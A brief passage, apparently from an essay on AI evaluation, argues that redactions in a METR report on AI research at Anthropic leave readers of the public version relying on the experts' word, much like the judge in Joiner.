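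Better access also doesn't guarantee that readers will see better evidence. In November, METR published a report on AI research at Anthropic with much of the key evidence redacted. The investigators may have seen excellent support for their conclusions, but readers of the public version, like the judge in *Joiner*, have little except the experts' word to connect the evidence with the conclusions.
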